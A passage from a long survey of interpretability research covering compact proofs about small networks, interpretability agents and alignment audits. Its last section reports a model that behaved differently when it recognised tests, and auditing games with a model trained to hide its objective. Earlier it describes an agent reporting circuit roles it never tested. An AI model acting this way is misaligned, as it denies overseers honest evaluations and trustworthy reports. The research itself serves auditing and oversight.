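| Also use what the head does with large and small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the path around the head | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof relies on attention producing a weighted average. If the network is right on certain sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and one other value, then it is also right on sequences that mix several other values. This leaves roughly 64³ combinations to check.

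The third proof uses the fact that a number's attention score depends mainly on its size and very little on the last number in the sequence. The program therefore doesn't have to check every combination of the two numbers. It can assume the worst value for whatever it doesn't check, which weakens the guarantee only slightly if the explanation is right.

This works like patching, except that the program replaces the unexplained parts with the most damaging values possible instead of averages or samples. Gross and colleagues also found that, for proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be better when the network's attention scores fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple.

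### Errors that add up

Proofs can lose a lot of accuracy by assuming worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose y is 0 or 10 and z is 0 or 1, and a program needs the minimum of

y + (z − y)

The true minimum is 0. If the program minimises the two terms separately, it uses y = 0 in the first and y = 10 in the second, and gets 0 and −10. Moving the second term's average over z, which is ½ − y, into the first term gives a better bound. The first term becomes ½ and the second becomes z − ½, whose minimum is −½, so the two minimums add up to 0. Without this regrouping, the 70.2% guarantee in the table falls to 34.9%.

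That trick requires knowing how the terms are related. For the small leftover errors that no explanation covers, the program has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. If each of ten layers adds an error of at most 0.01 and can at most double any error it receives, the limit after ten layers is

0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 10.23

The errors might mostly cancel, but a proof can't assume this without showing why. Even in the one-layer transformers, simplifying three matrices separately gave an error bound orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, understanding the main mechanism better won't remove this obstacle.

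### A dispute about group multiplication

Compact proofs have also helped researchers judge competing explanations of networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing one after another always gives one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and addition modulo 113 is another example.

In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed that these networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for its inputs x and y, then picks the answer z whose matrix matches the product. This extends the explanation of modular addition, where the matrices are rotations of a circle.

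*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, by Stander and colleagues, studied the same task and proposed a mechanism closer to elimination. A neuron might correspond to the set of all rearrangements that move object 2 to position 4. If the combined rearrangement is in that set, the neuron's two inputs cancel and it stays off. Otherwise, it can switch on and make answers outside the set more likely.

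Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that every network they examined showed both patterns. They also found a structure that both teams had missed. In a typical circuit, the weights come from five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the matrix for a rearrangement swaps these vectors around. The circuit has neurons for every pair of vectors b and b′, and their combined score for an answer z is

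−Σ w(b, b′) × (b · Rb′)

Here R is the matrix for "undo x, then z, then undo y" in the group's order of multiplication. The term w(b, b′) is a ReLU output that is zero when b and b′ are the same vector. If the vectors have length 1, the product b · Rb′ is 1 when R moves b′ onto b and −¼ otherwise.

For the right answer, R leaves every vector where it is, so the product is 1 only when b and b′ are the same. Those pairs have a weight of zero, and all the others add to the score. For a wrong answer, R moves some vectors onto different ones, so the product is 1 for some pairs that can have positive weights, which lowers the score.

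The explanation shortens the proof because the score depends only on R, not on x and y separately. If a network followed the formula exactly, checking one pair of inputs would therefore check all 14,400. The researchers' program works as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the formula exactly.
2. Run it once to find the margin by which the right answer wins.
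3. For each pair of inputs, limit how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Running a network on every input took 2.2 seconds on average, and the shorter proof took 0.75. The shorter proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half of the 100. Many of the networks in that half didn't fit the explanation. For example, some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. For the 55 networks without such visible departures, the proof guaranteed 91.7% accuracy on average.

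A proof based on Stander and colleagues' explanation guaranteed a minimum accuracy of only 0% for every network. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the ReLUs multiply matrices, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from their account. But Wu and colleagues warn that a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because people have to decide how to turn the explanation into a program and may assume worse cases than necessary. The earlier accounts were incomplete rather than simply wrong, since for a single neuron's input weights, the new structure is mathematically equivalent to having both of the earlier patterns.

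Successful proofs gave stronger evidence than interventions did. Stander and colleagues had supported their account by changing activations and observing the effects. When Wu's team repeated these interventions on a network that couldn't work as the account described, the results still supported the account.

### Generating the proof automatically

Each compact proof requires people to study a network and design a program for it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate this work with a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with one shared set of features. A general procedure would turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model.

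The procedure limits the gap between the model's activations and the crosscoder's version of them, one layer at a time:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between its inputs. Part of the new error comes from interactions between features in a neuron, because the proof accounts for only the strongest feature in each neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature made up only 30% of the total on average. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this share to 60%, and it still reproduced the activations almost as accurately.

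The errors are still too large to guarantee anything about the whole model. The method gives useful limits only within a single MLP layer, so for now it is better suited to finding interacting features than to proving accuracy.

### Turning a network into a program

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated a different step, the extraction of a readable program from a network. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from one item to the next.

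MIPS first looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly in testing. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs, and rounds weights that are nearly whole numbers. Next, it looks for discrete values in the hidden state. If the state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, every gap is a multiple of 1.5. Each value is therefore 1.5*n* + 0.2, where *n* is 1, 2, 4 or 5, and the network may be using the state to store *n*. Finally, MIPS tabulates how these integers change at each step and searches for a short formula that reproduces the table.

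For adding binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which represent two bits. MIPS produced a Python program with these rules, where c and d are the next digits to add:

digit = carry XOR c XOR d
new carry = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

This is the standard method for adding binary numbers. The researchers then proved by hand that it adds binary numbers of any length correctly, using Dafny, a language for writing programs with machine-checked proofs.

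The proof is about the extracted program. MIPS tests whether the program solves the task but doesn't prove that it matches the network on every input, so the network could still fail on longer numbers. A verifier could compare the program with the network over a limited set of inputs, as Hadad and colleagues do with a network and its circuit.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model in January 2024, could not solve from examples. The researchers had already dropped tasks that their networks didn't learn perfectly. MIPS failed when noise put wrong entries in its tables or when the network stored information in continuous values instead of integers. One such task was to report whether 0 or 1 had appeared more often.

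### Estimates instead of proofs

Because worst-case errors build up quickly, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate what a network will do instead of proving it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes this as combining interpretability with verification, using a mathematical explanation instead of a verbal one. ARC also funded Gross and colleagues' work on compact proofs.

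ARC wants these estimates to come from the weights, without running the network on examples. Suppose *a* and *b* are independent standard normal variables, which follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then a − b has mean 0 and variance 2, so each ReLU in the absolute-difference network outputs 1/√π on average. The average output is

2/√π ≈ 1.128

Sampling would take about 5,700 runs to estimate this with a typical error of 1%. ARC's *Competing with sampling* makes this comparison the research goal. ARC conjectures that, for any architecture, some method of reasoning from the weights is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

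The comparison matters most for rare events. A sample of a million inputs will probably miss a failure that happens once in 100 million. ARC proposes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Nobody can do this for a large trained model yet, and the estimate, unlike a sound proof, could be wrong.

In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method that beats sampling on networks with random weights. The method tracks an approximate distribution of activations through the layers, starting from a bell curve and correcting for departures from it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate some probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with errors below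 30%.

The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), covers only untrained networks. Training can create more complicated departures from the bell curve, which the method would have to track. ARC suggests giving the method extra information about where to look and updating that information during training, but has not yet shown that this works.

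### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these gets two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It has ten parameters and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 attempts.

ARC's analysis of this network led to an ideal version with simple weights. After reading x₀ and x₁, its hidden state is

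ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

These are the two neurons of the absolute-difference network. The output subtracts one from the other instead of adding them, so its sign shows which number is smaller.

The trained network approximates this. In the regions where it can make mistakes, its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2¹¹. The inputs it gets wrong therefore lie in two thin wedges beside the line x₀ = x₁, whose angles add up to about 2⁻¹¹ radians. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely in every direction, so the error rate is

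2⁻¹¹ / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured rate, and it takes only a few calculations.

To judge whether the explanation is complete, ARC measures how surprising its facts are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin flip. The signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, and comparing the two coefficients in four regions adds 4 more. In two other regions the coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹, which adds 11 bits each, for a total of 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training needed to find the network. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, but has not measured how much selection took place.

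| Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Over 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less understood; the estimate roughly matches sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly understood; no estimate matches sampling |

In the largest of these three networks, ARC found neurons that track the largest number so far while leaving out one position. These help because leaving out the largest number reveals the second-largest. ARC used this idea to design a 99% accurate network, but it has 22 hidden neurons, while the trained network has 16. Most of the trained network's neurons have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to the design. At the end of August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described matching sampling on such small networks as surprisingly difficult.

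This standard is much stricter than the one interpretability researchers usually apply. Knowing that a network tracks running maximums is useful even to someone who can't calculate its error rate. A program could produce an excellent estimate that nobody can read, and ARC accepts that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach. But the standard helps researchers find gaps that a plausible description can miss, and ARC argues that researchers who hope to understand language models fully should first be able to explain networks of this size.

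### Proofs written by AI

AI systems could reduce the work of writing proofs about networks, but they would still need a precise definition of the network. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lets users define, run and verify networks in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This reduces the risk that a theorem describes a slightly different network from the one that runs, for example because of rounding.

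*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, published in October 2026, reports theorems that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol derived. The model first worked in ordinary mathematical language, following instructions to try several proof strategies. The researchers then prompted for Lean versions, which a computer checked, and edited the code to make it readable and reusable.

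The theorems concern what attention layers with several heads can compute in principle, not what a particular trained network has learned. People also worked hard to state the question precisely and to choose a mathematical model for checking the results. A compact proof would need this work too, and an explanation of the particular network that keeps the leftover errors small.

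## AI agents that form and test hypotheses about components

A compact proof starts from an explanation, which people usually have to supply. Since 2023, researchers have given more of that work to language models. In the first systems, a model labeled neurons using data that a fixed program had collected. In later systems, called interpretability agents, a language model chooses and runs experiments on another model's components and revises its explanation based on the results.

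### From labels to experiments

The best-known labelling pipeline comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). A program ran 60,000 short text excerpts through GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and picked the five on which a given neuron fired most strongly. GPT-4 read these excerpts and wrote a short description of the neuron. A model then used only the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, and the description scored well if the predictions matched the real activations. Nick Cammarata, who came up with the idea, now argues that most neurons have one interpretable function.

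Most of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons scored poorly, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the work that people wrote better ones. Scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions after seeing how the neurons responded to them. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, note that scores were lower for neurons in larger models.

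*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two harder tests to the descriptions. The first checked whether a neuron fired on every mention of the concept in its description and on nothing else. The second checked whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled that concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts.

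A fixed pipeline can't design follow-up experiments based on its results. If a neuron fires on photographs of dogs on grass, images of dogs indoors and grass without dogs can help show whether it responds to the dogs, the grass or both. MAIA, introduced in 2024, was built to run this kind of follow-up test on vision models. MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* describes how MAIA proposes a hypothesis, runs an experiment, updates the hypothesis and repeats until it can answer the user's question.

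Using an agent costs more than labelling. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which compares ways to describe neurons in vision models, reports that running MAIA on 100 neurons cost about $65 in one image classifier and $116 in another. On the first attempt, MAIA produced no description for about 10 neurons in the first classifier and 20 in the second. Replacing the commercial model with smaller open ones didn't work, partly because they failed to write code that ran.

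### An agent for known circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Tal Haklay and colleagues applied the same idea to circuits in language models. People supply 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components, and the agent works out what each component does. It runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and has four tools:

- The logit lens converts a component's output into probabilities for the next token, as if the model stopped there.
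- Patching can take its replacement values from a prompt that the agent writes itself.
- An attention tool lists the positions a head attends to.
- A position tool numbers the tokens in a prompt, so that the agent can aim the other tools correctly.

The agent begins with attention and logit-lens results for ten prompts. In each round it analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, giving a reason for each experiment. Its instructions require some patching. When it stops requesting experiments, it gives a final description. Claude then groups the circuit's components by similar roles, without running further experiments.

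One run examined a name mover, an attention head that copies the right name to the output in the name-completion circuit. In the first results, the head put 0.81 of its attention on Joseph when Gregory was giving something. The agent considered several hypotheses, including that the head finds the recipient of a gift, finds whoever is not acting, or attends to an early position. The agent then tried sentences ending in "talked to" and "listened to", reversed the order of the names, added a third person, and replaced the people with companies.

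These are sensible experiments, and the original study did not need most of them. The agent was less careful in its final description, where it claimed that the head carries information about structure rather than the identity of a name, because patching didn't transfer particular names. Yet the logit lens decoded a particular name from the head's output with a probability close to 1, so the output must carry that name. The patch could have failed because the other name movers were still supplying the original name. The agent added that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested.

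### Six published circuits

Haklay's team tested the agent on six circuits that people had already explained.

| Task | Published roles | Components | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 6 | 18 heads | GPT-2 Small |
| Name completion | 7 | 14 heads | Pythia-160M |
| Greater-than | 2 | 8 heads and 4 MLPs | GPT-2 Small |
| Finishing a three-letter acronym | 3 | 8 heads | GPT-2 Small |
| Recalling an object's colour | 3 | 27 heads | GPT-2 Medium |
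| Recalling what is in a box | 4 | 64 heads | LLaMA-7B |

GPT-5 judged the agent's descriptions by matching each one to a role from the original study. A match counted as correct if the original researchers had given the component that role. Some tasks are easy to score well on because they have few roles. The greater-than circuit has only two, so random matching would be right about half the time.

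The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. For comparison, the researchers also ran the tools once on ten prompts, with randomly chosen prompts for patching, and asked Claude for a description in a single pass. Both the agent and the single pass often agreed with the published roles, but not consistently, and the agent was no better overall.

Haklay and colleagues think the comparison misses part of what the agent does. It tests its ideas on new kinds of sentence, which a score for matching a published role doesn't measure. Alternatively, the first batch of results may usually contain enough to guess the role, so further experiments rarely change the answer. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and the published roles turned out to be a poor standard for other reasons too.

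### Doubtful labels and remembered answers

Some disagreements came from the human labels. An earlier study had called one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. When the researchers ran the head on 150 samples of general text, it gave the most attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases. That is too often to be an accident, but the label does not fit most cases.

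The circuit for recalling what is in a box has 40 "value fetcher" heads, which supposedly attend to the right object and copy it. Over 500 examples, one head attended most to the right object 90% of the time, and another did so only 2% of the time. For a third, the logit lens favoured a wrong object from the prompt 66% of the time. An agent would lose points for describing these heads accurately.

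The models' memory of published results is a more serious problem. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the name-completion circuit without tools, it correctly listed all 16 heads from five of the six published groups by layer and number, and its only mistake in those groups was adding two extra heads to one of them. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered much of the circuit, but with more errors.

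Claude could recite the right answers, but its ordinary work as the agent did not reveal this. It never mentioned that it recognised the task, most of its descriptions used different words from the original study, and its answers were imperfect. A researcher who checked only for suspicious wording or perfect scores would have missed the problem.

Claude could also guess how a circuit works. When asked about the box circuit, it said it didn't know the study, but from one example prompt it suggested that early heads link each object to its box, middle heads move this information, and late heads find the queried box and copy its contents. This broadly resembles the published account. There are few sensible ways to do such a simple task, so an agent can produce a plausible role for a head without learning anything about that head.

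### Adding noise to the evidence

To find out whether the agent was using its experiments or its memory, the researchers corrupted the results of every tool. They shuffled each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

result shown = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

At α = 0 the agent receives the true result, and at α = 1 it receives only the shuffled result. Accuracy on the name-completion circuit fell substantially once α passed 0.7, for both the agent and the single pass. An agent that relied on memory alone would do equally well at α = 0 and α = 1.

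Accuracy hardly changed at lower levels of noise, which could mean that the agent was filling the gaps from memory or that the signal was still easy to see. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and the shuffle moves that 0.9 to a random word. At α = 0.5, each has a probability of about 0.45, and over ten prompts only the names form a pattern. At α = 0.8, "Mary" has about 0.18 and the random word 0.72.

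The test therefore rules out pure recitation. It does not show that Claude could have worked out the roles without having read about them, because recognising a familiar answer takes little evidence.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

The researchers also proposed a measure that needs no human labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it copies from there. The program swaps each set separately and measures the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of predictions agree:

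distance = ½ (√JSD after swapping where they attend + √JSD after swapping what they copy)

A good grouping should put heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. For each head, let *p* be its average distance to the rest of its group and *q* its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

(q − p) / the larger of p and q

If *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. These are the averages over all the heads in each circuit:

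| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Name completion, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The table has no row for the greater-than circuit because its attention heads all share one published role, so there is no second group to compare them with.

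The agent's groups were clearly better than random ones but usually worse than the groups people found. Results varied a lot between runs. On acronyms, the agent's best run scored 0.30, well above the published grouping. In four of the five circuits, runs with higher scores tended to agree more with the published groups, but in Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship.

Even the published groups score far below the maximum of 1, which may reflect flaws in the measure as well as in the groups. Two heads that are inactive on the chosen prompts will look identical, since swapping them changes nothing. The measure also does not assess the descriptions, so an agent could group the heads perfectly and still be wrong about what every group does. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept and acknowledge that it does not address every problem they found.

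### Circuits with answers nobody has published

Another way to avoid memorisation is to build circuits whose roles are known but don't appear in any paper. Khan and colleagues did this in June 2026 with 84 small transformers and newer language models. Each transformer imitates a short program, and its creators trained it to keep the program's structure while having realistic weights. One transformer reads letters and reports what fraction so far are "x", so "c, x, a" gives 0, ½, ⅓. Its first-layer MLP marks each "x", and a second-layer attention head averages the marks.

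The HyVE agent receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. It observes each component, then writes code to test up to three hypotheses about it, one at a time. After testing, it assigns the component one of five general roles, describes what the component does, and states what the whole circuit does. The last column of the table covers a separate test on a real model.

| Model running HyVE | Right general role | Description score (0 to 1) | Right account of the task | Code ran without errors | Roles correct in Llama 3 8B |
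|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | not run |

Always choosing the most common general role would be right for 44% of components, which makes the results in the first column less impressive. Two language models scored the descriptions and task accounts, and the lower of their two scores counted. Their scores agreed well with those of two people who rated 17 of the 163 components.

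People also reviewed the agents' work on these 17 components. The three commercial models' hypotheses almost always followed from their observations, but their tests were weaker. In one circuit that flags words typical of spam, an agent claimed that a component combined information from earlier words. The agent planned to replace some activations and switch off a neuron, which could show that the component mattered but not that it combined anything. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run.

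The last column comes from a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B. The study that found it appeared after the commercial models' reported training cutoffs. Three people judged the descriptions. Gemini, which described the artificial circuits best, did worst here, with seven of ten descriptions wrong. It often treated a component as a cause because the answer was visible in the component's output, although interventions showed that the component had little effect. This is only one circuit, but the result suggests that success on small artificial models may not carry over.

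Khan's team also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent running on the same Claude model but without HyVE's fixed steps. It described the task correctly as often as HyVE did, so accuracy alone would not have revealed how little it tested. It intervened on the model being studied in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and guessed from the examples without loading the model in the other 4.

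### Finding features as well as explaining them

All of these agents need to be told which component to study. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026) introduced InterpAgent to automate this choice too. It mostly studies sparse autoencoder features.

One part of InterpAgent finds features related to a topic the user asks about, such as Spanish. It assembles groups of prompts, records every feature's activation on them, and runs statistical tests to find features that respond more to one group than to the others. A language model then screens these candidates and rejects most of them. In a test on language families, it kept between 0.2% and 4%.

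A second part explains a feature by testing competing hypotheses. For each hypothesis, it writes and runs 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It scores each hypothesis in seven ways, ranks it against the others, and uses the hypothesis's weakest scores to guide a revision. If two different hypotheses do equally well, it reports that the feature may have several roles. It can also amplify or suppress the feature to check for a causal effect, but this check is optional and doesn't affect the ranking by default.

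The main result compares a label written in one attempt with the hypotheses from four rounds of revision. One of the revised hypotheses came first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But if the original label and the four revisions were all equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The first two results are close to 80% and GPT-4o mini's is lower, so these figures don't show that revising a label improves it.

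The scores also look noisy. One feature's first label was about knowledge and troubleshooting, and the revised labels correctly described the text as informal French. Two of these revisions have almost the same wording, but the feature responded to the expected examples 2.24 standard deviations more strongly than to the controls on prompts written for one, and 0.72 standard deviations less strongly on prompts written for the other. A difference that large between near-synonyms must come mostly from the particular prompts.

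Language models produce four of the seven scores, and nobody rated the explanations by hand. The closest comparison with human findings used a small transformer in which other researchers had already found four neurons that handle quotation marks. InterpAgent found two of them in under two minutes, compared with about a day of work for a researcher. However, people had chosen the 16 kinds of Python code to compare, which included strings with single and double quotation marks. One of the neurons it missed responds to both types of quotation mark, so comparing them could not reveal it.

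The method is cheap. With GPT-4o mini, it took 13 calls and cost about $0.006 per feature, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that it would cost about $0.12 per feature with GPT-5.4.

### Hypotheses from 13,000 studies

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) automates more of the research process than the other systems. After a user supplies a topic, one agent proposes a hypothesis, a second runs the experiments, a third verifies the results and a fourth decides what to revise. The first agent draws on a database of about 13,000 studies of how AI models work and another of 43 million papers from 26 fields. The second has a library of 32 methods with working code and notes on how each can fail.

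The verification agent traces every reported number back to a completed experiment and checks whether a conclusion still holds when the method, dataset or model changes. If it finds a problem, GPT-5.4 reviews the work separately before the system revises it. This is more thorough than having an agent judge its own test, but the reviewer is still a language model reading another model's account of the work.

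The best evidence for Mechanist concerns its experiments. The researchers asked it to test the main claims of 16 recent papers without access to the papers or their code. Three human experts scored its work between 83% and 92% on data, design, execution and analysis, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code, which sometimes used a different method from the one an experiment needed or tried only one intervention strength. Because the systems were given the claims, the exercise doesn't measure whether they can discover them.

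The evidence for its hypotheses is weaker. Only GPT-5.6 Sol scored them, for novelty, impact and testability. These scores rate how promising the hypotheses look before testing and don't measure how often they prove true.

Mechanist studied how models respond to prompts saying that James believes something false. In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head cut the model's accuracy at reporting James's belief from 86% to 34%, but barely affected its accuracy on the facts. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21%, while accuracy on James's belief rose to 100%. Switching off random heads changed little. Wang, Fang and colleagues call this a "mechanism theory of belief" and compare it with findings about how people reason about other minds.

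The interventions are good evidence that these heads do different things, but weaker evidence that the heads have anything to do with belief. The prompt contains James's belief but not the fact, so the same results would follow if one head copied answers from the prompt and the others promoted answers the model had learned in training. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by using a prompt that mentions the false answer but in which nobody believes it. The idea of belief came from the psychology in Mechanist's database, and a hypothesis about copying would have been less interesting but simpler.

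### Comparing the checks

| System | What people supply | How it checks its conclusions | What people rated | What only models rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haklay and colleagues' agent | Prompts and a circuit | Patching and new prompts | Nothing directly, though people wrote the published roles | Matches with those roles |
| HyVE | Examples and a circuit | An intervention for each hypothesis | 17 artificial components and 10 real ones | The other descriptions |
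| InterpAgent | A question or a feature | New prompts, with interventions optional | Nothing | Four of its seven scores |
| Mechanist | A topic | A verification agent and an outside model | 16 tests of published claims | The quality of new hypotheses |

Mechanist can run by itself, but Wang, Fang and colleagues recommend keeping people involved to make its findings more reliable. Khan's team reaches a similar conclusion about HyVE.

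### Which human failings the agents share

Agents remove much of the labour. An agent can make 14 tool calls for each of 64 heads and then repeat the process. It can also try kinds of sentence that a tired researcher would skip, as Haklay's agent did with companies and third parties.

More experiments help only if their results could change the agent's conclusions. When Khan's team removed HyVE's testing stage, its descriptions became only slightly worse, by 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accounts of the task worsened more, by 1 to 14 percentage points. For most components, the first hypothesis largely determined the final description. Either first hypotheses are usually right or the tests are too weak to overturn them, and the poor test plans suggest that weak tests are at least part of the reason. Haklay's agent is partly protected from this because it must list several hypotheses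 in every round.

Borrowed ideas are hard for an AI agent to avoid. People also look for mechanisms they have read about, but a language model has been trained on descriptions of nearly all of them and may propose one without identifying it as borrowed. Mechanist borrows openly from a database, which does seem to widen its search. Without the database, its hypotheses covered fewer topics and became repetitive sooner. Even a wide range of borrowed ideas may leave out a mechanism that nobody has described, such as the Pizza algorithm before 2023.

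Agents worsen the problem of fluent explanations that no experiment supports. People usually find it hard to write a detailed account of the result of an experiment they haven't run, but a language model can easily write one. Claude Code's descriptions of the circuits it never loaded were useless as evidence, even if they were correct. The simplest safeguard is to read the record of what an agent ran as well as its conclusions. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments in that record, so that a person can see when HyVE has run out of attempts and kept its last guess.

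## Auditing models too large to check exhaustively

No verifier can handle a whole modern chatbot, nobody has explained every part of one, and there are too many possible prompts to try them all. Anyone checking such a model for dangerous tendencies can therefore examine only a tiny sample of what it does. Researchers call this kind of investigation an alignment audit, and they call a language model that carries one out an auditing agent.

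### What a clean test record leaves open

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of its uses, and a tester tries it on n inputs drawn at random from those uses. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. To lower that bound to one expected failure, the tester would need 300 million tests without a failure.

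Unlike sampling, a proof covers every input in the specified set. Both methods require someone to define a failure in advance, so a tester who checks only for rudeness won't notice invented citations. The sampling bound also requires the tests to resemble real use, and this assumption fails if the model can recognise a test.

Nanda, Smith and colleagues describe how Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it deliberately chose the most ethical action in them. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations linked to this recognition. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Some of the increase could be a side effect of disturbing the model, which is hard to rule out.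 But running more of the original tests would only have tightened the bound on how often the model misbehaves when it recognises a test, not on how often it misbehaves when it doesn't.

### Hiding a goal and looking for it

Auditors of a real model can't know what they missed. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden problem, and another team investigates the model without knowing what the problem is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. With only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The teams also couldn't play again once they knew the answer.

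AI agents can play as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, published in July 2025, describes three kinds of agent:

- An investigator, with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, won the same game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.
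- An agent that builds tests for a named behaviour produced tests that could tell models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs.
- A red-teaming agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

If runs each succeed 13% of the time and fail independently, at least one of four will succeed about 43% of the time. Pooling more than four should therefore do better than 42%, unless the agents tend to miss the same things or the pooling step loses correct answers. Anthropic also developed the investigator on the game it used for the test, which may have inflated both figures.

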